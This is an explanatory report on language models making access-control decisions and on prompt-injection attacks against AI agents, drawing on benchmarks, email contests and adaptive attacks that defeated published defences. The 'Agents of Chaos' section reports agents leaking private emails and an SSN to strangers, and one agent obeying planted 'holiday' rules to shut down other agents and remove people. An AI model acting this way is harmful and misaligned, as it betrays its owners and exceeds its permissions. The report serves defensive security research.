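Neither the vendors nor Meta has published an error rate, so the available measurements come from researchers' tests. A model can wrongly grant access or wrongly refuse it. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors are of each kind, which depends on how many of the requests are legitimate.

Suppose a company's help desk receives 10,000 access requests in a year, none from an attacker. It should refuse 2% of them, mostly because the requester asked for the wrong folder or has changed jobs. A model makes the decisions, and it is right 95% of the time on both the requests it should grant and those it should refuse.

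| | Model grants | Model refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be granted | 9,310 | 490 | 9,800 |
| Should be refused | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The model wrongly grants 10 requests and wrongly refuses 490. Most of its refusals are mistakes (490 out of 680), so staff may get used to overruling it. Nobody is likely to complain about the 10 wrong grants, which may last until an access review catches them. A program that granted every request would be more accurate (98%) but would make 200 wrong grants. If the company should refuse 20% of requests instead of 2%, the same model would make 100 wrong grants.

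### When people disagree about the right answer

*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025), a study from ETH Zurich and Huawei, compared models' decisions about smartphone permissions with people's. The researchers had 307 people in the US and UK each write a privacy statement, a short description in ordinary words of what they were willing to share, and then decide whether popular Android apps should have access to their calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone or photos. The participants made 14,682 decisions, not counting answers such as "not sure".

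Many of the tasks named only an app and a permission. Another 27 described a situation, and the researchers sorted these into three groups. Six requests were essential to something the user had just tried to do, such as camera access for a video call. Six were "sensitive", meaning the user had no apparent reason to agree, as when Instagram asks for the camera after the user likes a post. The other 15 depended on the user's preferences. In one, the language app Duolingo offers three days of a subscription in exchange for access to the user's contacts, and 86% of participants refused.

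Many of these requests have no single correct answer, so the study used several standards, including the majority's decision on each task. Six models that had not seen any privacy statements agreed with the majority on between 75% and 86% of tasks, with GPT-4.1 agreeing most often. But the majority also made mistakes, refusing only four of the six sensitive requests when the researchers thought all six should be refused. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, so they agreed with the majority on only 67% of them. Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused three. Some models granted unnecessary access when the reason sounded plausible, for example that a booking app needs the user's location because it offers a location-based service.

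The second standard was each participant's own decision, and agreement with it varied much more. Mistral Medium 3 agreed with one participant on 26.92% of decisions and with another on 91.49%. Groschupp and colleagues then personalised two models by giving them each participant's privacy statement. Average agreement rose from 66.49% to 70.42% for GPT-4o and from 67.40% to 69.93% for Mistral.

These average changes are modest, but agreement rose by about 55 percentage points for one participant and fell by 33 for another. Mistral's lowest score dropped to 17.07%. In the most extreme cases, personalisation helped people who stated a strong preference and acted on it. Some of the people it hurt had also stated a strong preference, but then decided the opposite way.

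Personalisation also changed the kinds of mistakes the models made. The share of cases in which GPT-4o granted access that the participant refused fell from 16.36% to 10.43%, while the share in which it refused access that the participant granted rose from 17.15% to 19.15%. Mistral also became more cautious overall, but on sensitive requests its grants against the participant's decision doubled, from 4.38% to 8.77%. A permissive statement can lead a model to grant access it would otherwise refuse.

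The researchers also showed participants some of personalised GPT-4o's decisions, with its reasons, and asked whether they agreed. Where participants had originally disagreed with the model about whether to allow access, they now sided with it 49% of the time. They accepted the model's view more often when it was stricter than they had been (60%) than when it was more permissive (27%). The study doesn't show whether they changed their minds because they noticed something they had missed or just because the model was persuasive.

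From these results, Groschupp and colleagues estimate that the model decided correctly between 79% and 99% of the time, depending on the type of task. They count a decision as correct if the model and the participant first agreed, or if they disagreed and either later feedback or the researchers' own standard favoured the model. Initial agreements therefore count as correct even when both granted a request they should have refused. On sensitive requests, the estimate based on the researchers' standard is 93.48%, but the model met that standard in 86.51% of decisions and wrongly granted the remaining requests, about 13%. The difference of about seven percentage points between the two figures consists of mistakes that the model and the participant both made.

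These figures don't transfer easily to a company. A phone's owner may share her contacts with whomever she likes, so her preference is a reasonable standard, but whether Paul should see the finance folder doesn't depend on his preference. The models had also learned about popular apps during training but may know nothing about a company's internal software, which the researchers say could matter for enterprise systems. Most importantly, the researchers excluded prompt injection and false app descriptions from the attacks they considered. They assumed that apps ask for more than they need but don't try to trick the model.

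### When written rules settle the answer

Company policies often determine who should have access, so researchers can write a program that works out the correct answer to each test request. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, did this for questions about databases. They used two existing collections of questions, Spider and BIRD, and invented four roles for each database, ranging from full read access to very little. A model was supposed to answer a question only if the user's role gave access to all the necessary tables and columns.

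On the BIRD questions, GPT-4o-mini refused 76.2% of forbidden requests when it had to check permissions and write the database query in a single step, and only 64.9% of its refusals were correct. When one model wrote the query and another checked it against the policy, they refused 94.7% of forbidden requests, and 77.5% of refusals were correct. A query that names its tables is probably easier to check than a question that only implies them. Longer policies made every design less reliable.

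Zisad reports much higher accuracy for LLMAC, the system that makes a language model the formal decision point. The model, Mistral 7B, learned seven rules for a university homework system. For example, only the author may submit an assignment, and nobody may grade it until it has at least two reviews. Only a tenth of the 10,000 synthetic requests were used for training because computing power was limited. LLMAC scored 98.5% on a synthetic test, compared with 14.5% for role-based access control, 58.5% for attribute-based access control, and 27.5% for a baseline that lets each file's owner decide who may use it.

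The role-based baseline did worse than a coin toss. But the baselines evidently applied only some of the conditions, so their low scores don't show that ordinary software is bad at such decisions. The program that labelled the requests had to apply all seven rules, and it would score 100% by definition.

LLMAC's own scores also fit a much cruder explanation. Zisad does not give the size of the test set, but suppose it contained 200 requests:

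- 26 uploads, which the rules always allow
- 38 requests to replace an assignment, of which only three were legitimate
- 136 requests of other kinds, none of them legitimate.

A program that granted every upload and refused everything else would get 197 of these right, or 98.5%. It would be right on 92.1% of the replacements and 100% of everything else, as LLMAC was. Its precision, recall and F1 score, which are other common measures of accuracy, would also match LLMAC's if averaged over the two possible answers, grant and refuse. A program that granted everything would get 29 right, or 14.5%, the same as the role-based baseline. In the paper's seven sample decisions, LLMAC grants the upload and refuses the other six requests.

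Other test sets could produce the same scores, so this reconstruction doesn't prove that the model learned such a shortcut. The published results don't show that it learned the harder rules either. A convincing test would include many legitimate and illegitimate requests of each kind, so the model couldn't score well by giving the same answer every time.

In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) three small models to check permissions before answering. The model first writes down which permission the request needs, then which permissions the user has, then whether they match, and only then answers or refuses. The training examples came from five existing data sets covering general knowledge, hazardous science, questions about documents, and actions on a phone, to which the researchers added synthetic permissions. In the general-knowledge set,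 for instance, each subject had its own permission, so a user might have the one for law but not the one for chemistry.

The test sets ranged from 155 to 2,809 questions. The trained models refused nearly all requests from users who had the wrong permission or none, but the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, failed to refuse 6.54% of questions about hazardous science from users with no permission. Models with ordinary fine-tuning almost never refused. Another baseline added a separate classifier to identify the permission each question needed. It refused some questions about general knowledge and hazardous science, but far fewer questions whose answers depended on a supplied document.

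Permission checks reduced accuracy only slightly on phone actions. Authorised users got the right action between 94.5% and 96.1% of the time, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy fell more on general knowledge, from 67.32% to 57.00% for Mistral. These figures count both wrong answers and wrongful refusals as failures, so they don't show how many authorised users the models refused.

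Li and colleagues also inserted false statements into the model's written check, for example that an authorised user's permission did not match. The refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%, so the final answer depended on the written check. This dependence makes the check useful, but it also means that one mistaken line can determine the outcome.

For documents and tools, the model receives the required permissions and the user's permissions as labels in its input. A few lines of ordinary code can compare the two lists without error. The model is more useful when it has to work out which permission a question needs, because that requires understanding the question. None of these tests covers the decision at the help desk. Paul lacks the label for the finance folder, so a model trained this way should refuse to show him its contents. But he is asking the company to give him the label, and the model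 would have to judge whether he has a good reason and a real approval.

### Which permissions does a task need?

An agent with delegated authority needs enough rights for its task and preferably no more. OAuth, the usual system for delegating access to software, divides these rights into scopes, which are named permissions in a token. A scope such as "files.read" may let the agent read every file the user can. Surapani and colleagues point out that a request such as "summarize and send the report" includes a goal, but not which files the agent may open or who may receive the result. Something has to infer these limits before the agent starts.

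El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, used a language model to decide which scopes an agent gets. In their design, a trusted intermediary records the user's request and passes it to the server that issues tokens. When the agent requests scopes, a model on that server compares each one with the user's request and leaves out those that the task doesn't seem to need. An agent asked to list a company's search services would get the scope for that, but not one for listing all the company's cloud subscriptions.

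The Cisco researchers had no suitable records of real requests, so they built a synthetic data set called ASTRA. They selected tools from 12 real servers and had GPT-4o write tasks that needed one, two or three of them. For the incorrect requests, they took 80% of the tools from the same server as the right tool and 20% from a different one. GPT-4o also judged the requests.

| Tools the task needs | Accuracy | Share of valid requests granted | Share of grants that were valid |
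|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Two | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Three | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The model judged each tool separately, and it often failed to identify why a three-tool task needed a particular one. Each tool adds a chance of wrongful refusal, and a task can fail if the agent lacks even one. When El Helou and colleagues considered the decisions on a task together, the wrongful refusal rate reached 78% for three-tool tasks. The published scores imply that the share of invalid requests the model granted also rose, from about 7% for one-tool tasks to 13% for three-tool tasks.

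The wording of the task made a large difference. The model granted 86% of valid requests on three-tool tasks from Toucan, another synthetic data set, compared with 57% on ASTRA's. Toucan's tasks often listed the required actions one by one, while ASTRA's left the model to infer them. A busy employee is more likely to write something like "get everything ready for the audit", so ASTRA may be the more realistic test.

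Better methods may reduce these errors. *CAPMAS* (2026) reports that a small model trained for the purpose retrieved all the needed permissions for about 91% of tasks in ASTRA and another data set. It chose from 3,176 tools and took 17 milliseconds. But the tools were all known in advance, and the model could select up to ten for a task, so it might also have retrieved permissions that the task didn't need.

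Some access decisions may have no single correct answer, even for a perfect model. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes a task in Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to an organisation's data, for which either of two permissions is enough. Each allows some things that the other doesn't, so neither is narrower. A test that accepts only one would count the other as a mistake. The company may have good reason to prefer one, depending on which additional data each permission exposes, but a model couldn't tell that from the user's request.

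### When an attacker chooses the requests

The model at the imaginary help desk wrongly grants 5% of bad requests. That figure is an average over 200 requests from people who made ordinary mistakes, and the chance of success can differ from one request to another. The model might refuse most of them every time and grant a few every time, and an attacker would try to send one of those few.

In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), models rejected almost 100% of requests from clearly unauthorised roles, such as outsiders. When the role was only slightly wrong for the request, the better models detected the problem about 70% of the time. Suppose 180 of the help desk's 200 bad requests are obvious and 20 are subtle. A model with these detection rates would refuse about 194 of them, or 97%, and wrongly grant the other six. An attacker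 who sent only subtle requests to the same model would succeed about 30% of the time.

The attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, he would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁴) and about a 90% chance in 45. Real attempts are not independent. Sending identical text to a model that always gives the same answer would gain him nothing, and repeated requests might attract attention. But he can change the wording and learn from each refusal. Once he finds a version that works, he may be able to reuse it, as the people who took over Instagram accounts did.

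In the original example, the company could expect about 10 wrong grants a year because it received only 200 requests that it should refuse. An attacker can also add hundreds more, all built around the same weakness. Honest employees keep asking for the same things as before, so the rate of wrongful refusals may stay near 5%. The company could therefore see no change in complaints while the number of wrong grants rises.

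## How often do attacks succeed in controlled tests?

Published attack success rates for language-model agents range from under 1% to 100%, and a single experiment can produce both figures. The rates differ partly because researchers count different things. One study may count the share of malicious emails that worked, another the share of tasks in which at least one of several hundred attempts worked, and a third the share of attackers who eventually succeeded. The tests also differ in what the attacker knew and could see, which can affect the success rate as much as the choice of model.

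### AgentDojo's simulated office

Researchers often test agents in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of four simulated workplaces: an office with email, a calendar and cloud storage; a Slack workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. Each has user tasks, such as counting today's appointments, and attacker goals, such as emailing the attacker a security code from the user's inbox. AgentDojo pairs every task with every goal in the same workplace. The office's 40 tasks and six goals make 240 pairs, and the 2024 paper had 629 pairs across all four workplaces. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the total at over 900.

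In each pair, the attacker's text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email, and the agent comes across it while working on the user's task. A conventional program then checks the simulated accounts, for example to see whether the agent sent the security code. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because a planted instruction that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

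The tests use three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of pairs, each combining a user task with an attacker's goal, in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

An agent that rarely carries out the attacker's goal may simply be bad at completing tasks. Command R+, a model from Cohere, carried out the attacker's goal in only 0.95% of pairs, but it completed only 25% of the tasks when there was no attack. GPT-4o completed 69% of the tasks and carried out the attacker's goal in 48% of pairs. Ability wasn't the only factor, since Claude 3 Opus completed almost as many tasks as GPT-4o (67%) but carried out the attacker's goal in only 11% of pairs.

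Those models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest, but the experiments on wording are still useful. The attacks above all used one fixed message, which told the model to do the attacker's task first and addressed both the model and the user by name. Getting one of the names wrong roughly halved the attack's success rate. Three other phrasings worked on GPT-4o in only 4% to 6% of pairs, so a researcher who tested only one of them would have concluded that GPT-4o resisted about 95% of attacks. When the researchers tried all four phrasings and counted a pair as a success if any of them worked, the rate reached 58%.

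The most effective defence in 2024 made the model choose the tools it needed before it read any outside text, and removed the rest. An agent asked to summarise email, for example, would then have no tool for sending it. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. The defence couldn't help in the 17% of cases where the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. A help-desk agent would often be in that position, because legitimate requests also require the tool that adds people to groups.

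### An email contest

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant, held between December 2024 and April 2025. Most of the organisers were from Microsoft. Each competitor wrote an email to an imaginary user, who then asked her assistant to summarise her recent mail or answer a question about it. The competitor's goal was to make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address without the user requesting it. In the hardest version, the message had to contain a profit forecast from another email in her mailbox. The assistant ran on either GPT-4o-mini or Phi-3-medium, a smaller model from Microsoft.

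The competitors knew which defence they faced and how the assistant retrieved emails. After each submission they learned which stages it had passed, and failed attempts carried no penalty. They couldn't see the assistant's answers, its private instructions or the exact name of the tool for sending mail.

In the first phase, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions. About 3,000 of these, or 0.8%, got past the defence and made the assistant send exactly the required message. Detectors stopped another 21,400 that would otherwise have worked, or about seven in eight of all the emails that could have succeeded. Emails that escaped detection triggered the sending tool 4% of the time, compared with 19% for those the detectors caught. Wording forceful enough to redirect the model may also be easier to detect.

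The attackers look much more successful if one counts teams instead of emails. These are the shares of teams that eventually solved the hardest version on GPT-4o-mini, out of those that tried:

| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier trained to spot planted instructions | 60% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it | 53% |
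| TaskTracker, which looks for a change in the model's internal activity after it reads outside text | 44% |
| A second language model that judges each email | 32% |
| All of these together | 17% |

About one team in six therefore beat the full set of defences, although fewer than one email in a hundred worked in the contest. Across all versions, successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against the text classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the judge, and a company might well notice a contractor sending it that many strange emails.

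For the second phase, the organisers improved the detectors, rewrote the assistant's instructions and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. Over five weeks, no one successfully attacked GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were on. Because the organisers made these changes together, the result doesn't show which of them helped.

In a later revision of the paper, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the contest's emails against models that the competitors had not attacked. The emails triggered the sending tool in 58% of cases with GPT-4o, 47% with GPT-5 mini, 23% with GPT-5 set to reason at length, and 32% with SecAlign, the version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection. In earlier tests of agents, attacks had succeeded at most 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and under 5% of the time against SecAlign. Those tests reused a fairly small number of fixed templates, while many of the contest's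 emails read like ordinary messages from a colleague.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new emails using techniques from the contest. Ninety of them (18%) worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten (2%) on GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the emails that failed, so a persistent attacker could probably do better. The 2% also covers only this type of attack, and Choi and colleagues' forged records worked far more often on an agent based on GPT-5.2. Companies can now buy newer models, which may resist more attacks, but a low success rate against a fixed list of old emails would be weak evidence that they do.

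### Published defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on the kinds of attack they designed it to stop. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations instead attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapted to each one. They tested eight in AgentDojo, using 80 pairs of one task and one attacker goal. Of the other four, two were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a model, and two had simpler tests in which the model used no tools.

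The researchers automated the attack against the eight defences. One language model wrote several versions of the planted text, the agent processed each one, and another model scored how close each came to the attacker's goal. The first model then used the scores and the agent's output to write better versions, and the process repeated for up to 800 attempts. A pair counted as a success for the attacker if any attempt worked. The table compares the automated attack with AgentDojo's fixed message for some of the defences.

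| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Model Armor, Google's detector | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard, another detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
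| MELON, which runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed message never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded in three-quarters of the pairs. Some defences made GPT-5 Mini harder to attack. Of the defences, PIGuard protected Gemini 2.5 Pro the most, but with PIGuard the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

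With Llama 3.3 as the agent's model, the automated attack succeeded against MELON in 76% of pairs without information about how MELON worked. When the attacking model had this information, it wrote text that had a different effect in MELON's second run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that both the participants and the automated attack attempted. The automated attack succeeded in 69% of these combinations, and the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

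Most individual submissions still failed. For example, when the defence was to repeat the user's request, 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded on GPT-5 Mini. The published success rate is 0.0% for three combinations of model and defence, which seems inconsistent with the claim that competitors beat every challenge, unless the figures were rounded down.

Few real attackers get this much feedback, because someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually can't watch it work. They may be able to practise on their own copy of the same product, as the researchers who attacked commercial assistants did, but they won't have the company's private instructions or data. Nasr and colleagues assumed a well-informed attacker with plenty of computing power, which is normal in security research. Their figures are better evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve than of what an ordinary phishing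 email will do.

They also left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because planted text could not have changed the plan in most of their scenarios.

### How the number of tries changes the risk

The earlier help-desk calculation uses the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds, where p is the chance of success per attempt. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%.

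| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts aren't independent, which can help attackers or defenders. Suppose that 99 companies' help desks always refuse a particular forged email and one always accepts it, so the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one of the 100 companies at random and sends it the email 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, because the help desk's answer never changes. An attacker who sends the email once to each company is certain to succeed at one of them.

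In tests by Nasr and colleagues, some pairs were evidently much harder to attack than others. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, half of the successful searches found a working text within 58 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 1.2%, and the attack would have succeeded in more than 99.9% of pairs within 800 attempts. The actual figure was 75%, and the researchers report that most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts.

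The email contest has a similar pattern. Teams made an average of 89 submissions before beating the text classifier, with a standard deviation of 426. If attempts were independent and always had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would be about the same as the average. Because it is much larger, a few teams must have needed far more attempts than the rest.

Attackers also learn from earlier attempts. Nasr and colleagues used one model to attack another that was protected by a defence called Data Sentinel. The target refused all the early attempts, but the attacking model then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them. People can also carry such discoveries from one target to another. In the contest Nasr and colleagues ran, 44% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with spotlighting switched on, compared with 29% without it. Spotlighting may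 have made the model weaker, but the people who attacked that version may also have happened to be more skilled or experienced. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that success per submission in their contest depended partly on where teams chose to focus.

Defenders can make further attempts less useful by blocking a sender, investigating a run of refusals or changing the model. These measures would not help much if the attacker had already practised elsewhere and found a text that worked. A company that wants to use the attack success rate a vendor reports therefore needs to know how many tries the testers had, what they could see after each one, and whether they revised the attacks that failed.

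### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

In the tests described so far, a genuine user gave the agent its task and the attacker only wrote text for it to read. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), attackers could talk to the agents directly and change tactics after a refusal. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make six agents misbehave. Each agent had an owner, an email account, access to Discord, and its own virtual machine, on which it could run almost any command. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

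The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, unless the requests looked openly harmful. One researcher complained to an agent called Ash about lost emails, accused it of breaching privacy and said time was running out. He then asked for a list of recent messages to help solve the problem. Ash gave him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, it gave him the text of nine unrelated emails.

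Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for the social security number in an email. It then disclosed the whole email, including that number and a bank account number, to a researcher who mentioned the owner by name, invented an urgent project, and asked for recent messages and their contents. Jarvis apparently treated the number as sensitive when the request named it, but didn't check whether the person asking was allowed to read the mailbox.

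The attack in which an impostor used the owner's Discord name also failed at first. In the channel where the agent had already refused the impostor's requests, it compared his permanent user ID with the owner's and refused again. He then opened a new private channel, and the agent accepted the name because it had no record there of its earlier suspicions. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services that have no reliable ID.

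In another case, a researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory but did not control who could edit it. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents were supposed to behave in particular ways. Ash followed the new rules, tried to shut down other agents and removed people from the server.

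Shapira and colleagues looked for failures without measuring how often they happen, so they give no success rates. They also report attacks that failed. The agents were early prototypes that often broke down without any attacker, and they could rewrite their own operating instructions. A company could prevent some of these failures with ordinary permission checks. Still, the cases show that a fairly recent model with an email account can treat a confident stranger as entitled to give it orders.

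### Has any test measured wrongly granted access?

Some tests come close to measuring attacks on access decisions. In Hossen's tests, browser agents approved someone's access request when the user had asked only for a summary. The agents wrongly granted a permission, but judging access requests wasn't part of their task.

In one of the successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues published, an agent invited a new user to a company's Slack workspace and added him to a channel. The planted text described the invitation as a security check required before the agent could do the user's task. The invitation would give an outsider continuing access to the channel's messages. The researchers don't report a separate success rate for attacks of this kind. In the false-name attack on Discord, the agent reassigned administrative access, but this was a single case.

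None of these tests measures how often an agent that decides access requests would approve one based on forged evidence. AgentDojo's method doesn't transfer easily, because its attacker usually wants something the user didn't ask for, such as an email to a stranger. A help-desk agent is supposed to add people to groups, and the attack gets it to add the wrong person. Debenedetti and colleagues recognise a similar problem with a hotel listing that makes an agent recommend that hotel, since the user asked for a recommendation but an outsider determined which hotel the agent chose.

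A test for Paul's case would need pairs of requests that look the same, one with a genuine approval from Helen and one with a forged approval. The agent would need a way to ask Helen whether she had given the approval. The testers would have to count the honest contractors the agent turned away as well as the impostors it let in, since an agent that refused everyone would have an attack success rate of zero.

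## What should an agent be allowed to read and do?

An organisation can reduce the harm from a planted instruction or a forged document by limiting the rights of the agent that reads it. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the rights it needs for its work. Limiting rights does not make the model harder to fool. If one malicious email in a hundred redirects an assistant, that rate will stay the same after an administrator removes half of the assistant's permissions, but the attacker will be able to reach less.

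### Three ways to give an agent its rights

Suppose Ruth, who owns the finance folder, asks her assistant to check the figures in an email from Paul against the March forecast. Paul's email also contains a planted instruction telling the assistant to collect everything it can find about the company's finances.

The assistant might use one shared service account for every employee. This account must be able to open anything any of them might ask about, so Paul's email could lead the assistant to payroll records that Ruth can't see. The file service's log would show the shared account but might not show that the request came from Ruth's session.

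The assistant might instead have all of Ruth's rights and no others. Microsoft 365 Copilot works roughly this way, running every prompt with the permissions of the user who enters it. Paul's email could then reach only what Ruth can open, but after ten years at the company she may be able to open a great deal. EchoLeak exploited this broad access, as did the three later email attacks described in AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

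An access token limited to the task would let the assistant read only Paul's email and the March forecast, and only for a few minutes. The planted instruction could still distort the comparison, or cause the assistant to leak the forecast if it had a way to send data out. But the assistant could not open the other files in the folder.

### The intersection rule

An agent should have only the permissions that the user, the agent and the task all allow. If U, A and T are the sets of permissions that each allows, the agent's effective rights are U ∩ A ∩ T.

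| Permission | Ruth | Her assistant | This task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Paul's email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read the March forecast | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read the rest of the finance folder | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Add people to "finance-read" | Yes | No | No | Blocked |
| Read the payroll database | No | Yes | No | Blocked |

In the payroll row, an employee asks an agent for salaries that only the agent may see. Checking the user's rights as well as the agent's is enough to prevent the agent from revealing them. Paul's attempt to reach the rest of the finance folder passes both checks, so only the task limit stops it. The system must set that limit from Ruth's request before the assistant reads Paul's email. Otherwise, Paul could write text that widens the limit.

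One action may need several permissions, and it should be allowed only if the effective rights include all of them. Li and colleagues trained models to check this themselves, but ordinary software can run the check outside the model, where the wording of an email can't influence the result.

Some products combine rights differently. Microsoft documents an agent for cloud services that uses its own permission when it has one and otherwise asks to borrow the user's temporarily. With the user's consent, the agent can therefore do anything that either of them may do, the union of their rights instead of the intersection. This helps during an outage, when the agent may need to restart a server that its own permissions don't cover. But removing a permission from the agent doesn't always prevent the action, because a user who has that permission can lend it to the agent. In the cautious "review"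 mode, the agent asks before it changes anything, but it reads without asking wherever its own permissions allow.

### How a token carries the user's rights

OAuth can pass a user's authority through an intermediate service in what developers call an on-behalf-of exchange. Products differ in the details, but Ruth's assistant would typically obtain the forecast like this:

1. Ruth signs in to the chat application. An authorisation server, which issues tokens, authenticates her and gives the application a sign-in token. The token names Ruth as the user and the assistant's service as its only valid recipient.
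2. The application sends the assistant's service her request and the sign-in token.
3. The file service would reject the sign-in token, which is meant for a different recipient. The assistant's service therefore sends it back to the authorisation server, proves its own identity with a separate credential, and asks for a token to read files for Ruth.
4. The authorisation server checks that the sign-in token is genuine, current and meant for this assistant. It also checks that Ruth or an administrator has consented to the assistant reading her files. It then issues a short-lived file token that only the file service will accept.
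5. The assistant's service requests the March forecast and presents the file token. The file service checks the token's signature, recipient, expiry and scope, and then whether Ruth may open that particular file.
6. If every check passes, the file service returns the forecast, and the host adds its text to the model's context.

The host should hold both tokens and keep them out of the model's context, so planted text can't make the model reveal them.

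*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines a general format for swapping one token for another and distinguishes delegation from impersonation. Under delegation, the file token can name Ruth as the user and the assistant as the party acting for her. Under impersonation, the token names only Ruth, so the file service can't distinguish her requests from her assistant's or apply stricter rules to the assistant.

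The exchange enforces the limits on the user and the agent, but often not the limit on the task, because a single scope may cover every file Ruth can open. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), another IETF standard, lets an application request more specific permissions, such as reading one file. The authorisation server and the file service must both support such requests.

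### Standards for agent identity

Standards bodies are now adapting these methods to agents. At the IETF, Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025) proposed an OAuth extension in which the user consents to a named agent, and the resulting token identifies the user, the application and the agent. Their document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may submit and that expires after six months unless renewed.

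The OpenID Foundation's discussion paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) concludes that existing standards can handle an agent that uses tools inside one organisation, and that the harder cases are agents that work across organisations, run unattended for long periods, or pass tasks to other agents. It favours explicit delegation over impersonation. The foundation's Authorization API standardises the request sent to a decision point, but not the proof of who is acting for whom.

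In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a non-binding concept paper on identity and authorisation for software agents. NIST asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents, limit their rights and record their actions, and proposed a project to demonstrate existing standards.

This work should make it easier to tell which agent acted and for whom. That matters most when one agent hands a task to another, because each hand-over should be able to narrow the original user's rights but never widen them. However, the tokens do not record why the agent chose an action. If Paul's email leads Ruth's assistant to open a file within the token's limits, the token is still genuine and still names the right people.

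### Filtering documents before or after the search

Retrieval needs the same limits, because a search component can put text into the model's context without the user opening a file. If the model receives a passage that the user isn't allowed to read, it may reveal the passage even when instructed to keep it secret. The software therefore has to remove forbidden passages before they reach the model. It can do this before or after the search.

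Suppose Paul asks when the company pays contractors, and the system gives the model the ten most relevant passages. If it searches everything and filters afterwards, eight of the ten might come from a finance folder he isn't allowed to read, leaving him with two. He would miss any good passages further down the list that he is allowed to read, because the search stopped at ten. He might also infer from the number of missing results that the company holds restricted documents on the subject. If the system first limits the search to documents Paul may read, he gets the ten best passages from those.

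Filtering first usually produces a better answer, but it requires the search index to hold a copy of each document's permissions, which can be out of date. If Ruth removes Paul from "finance-read" at nine in the morning and the index updates at midnight, Paul can search the folder for another 15 hours. Filtering afterwards can check each result against the file service's current permissions. A system can do both by narrowing the search with the copied permissions and then checking the ten results with the file service. This requires ten permission checks per question instead of one for every document in the company. It prevents the system from disclosing a document when the copy allows more access than the file service does, but someone who gained access this morning may still have to wait for her documents to appear.

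Other settings have delays too. Microsoft warns that a change to the policy keeping labelled documents out of Copilot's answers can take up to four hours to apply, so an administrator who discovers a leak can't assume that a new rule will protect the documents immediately.

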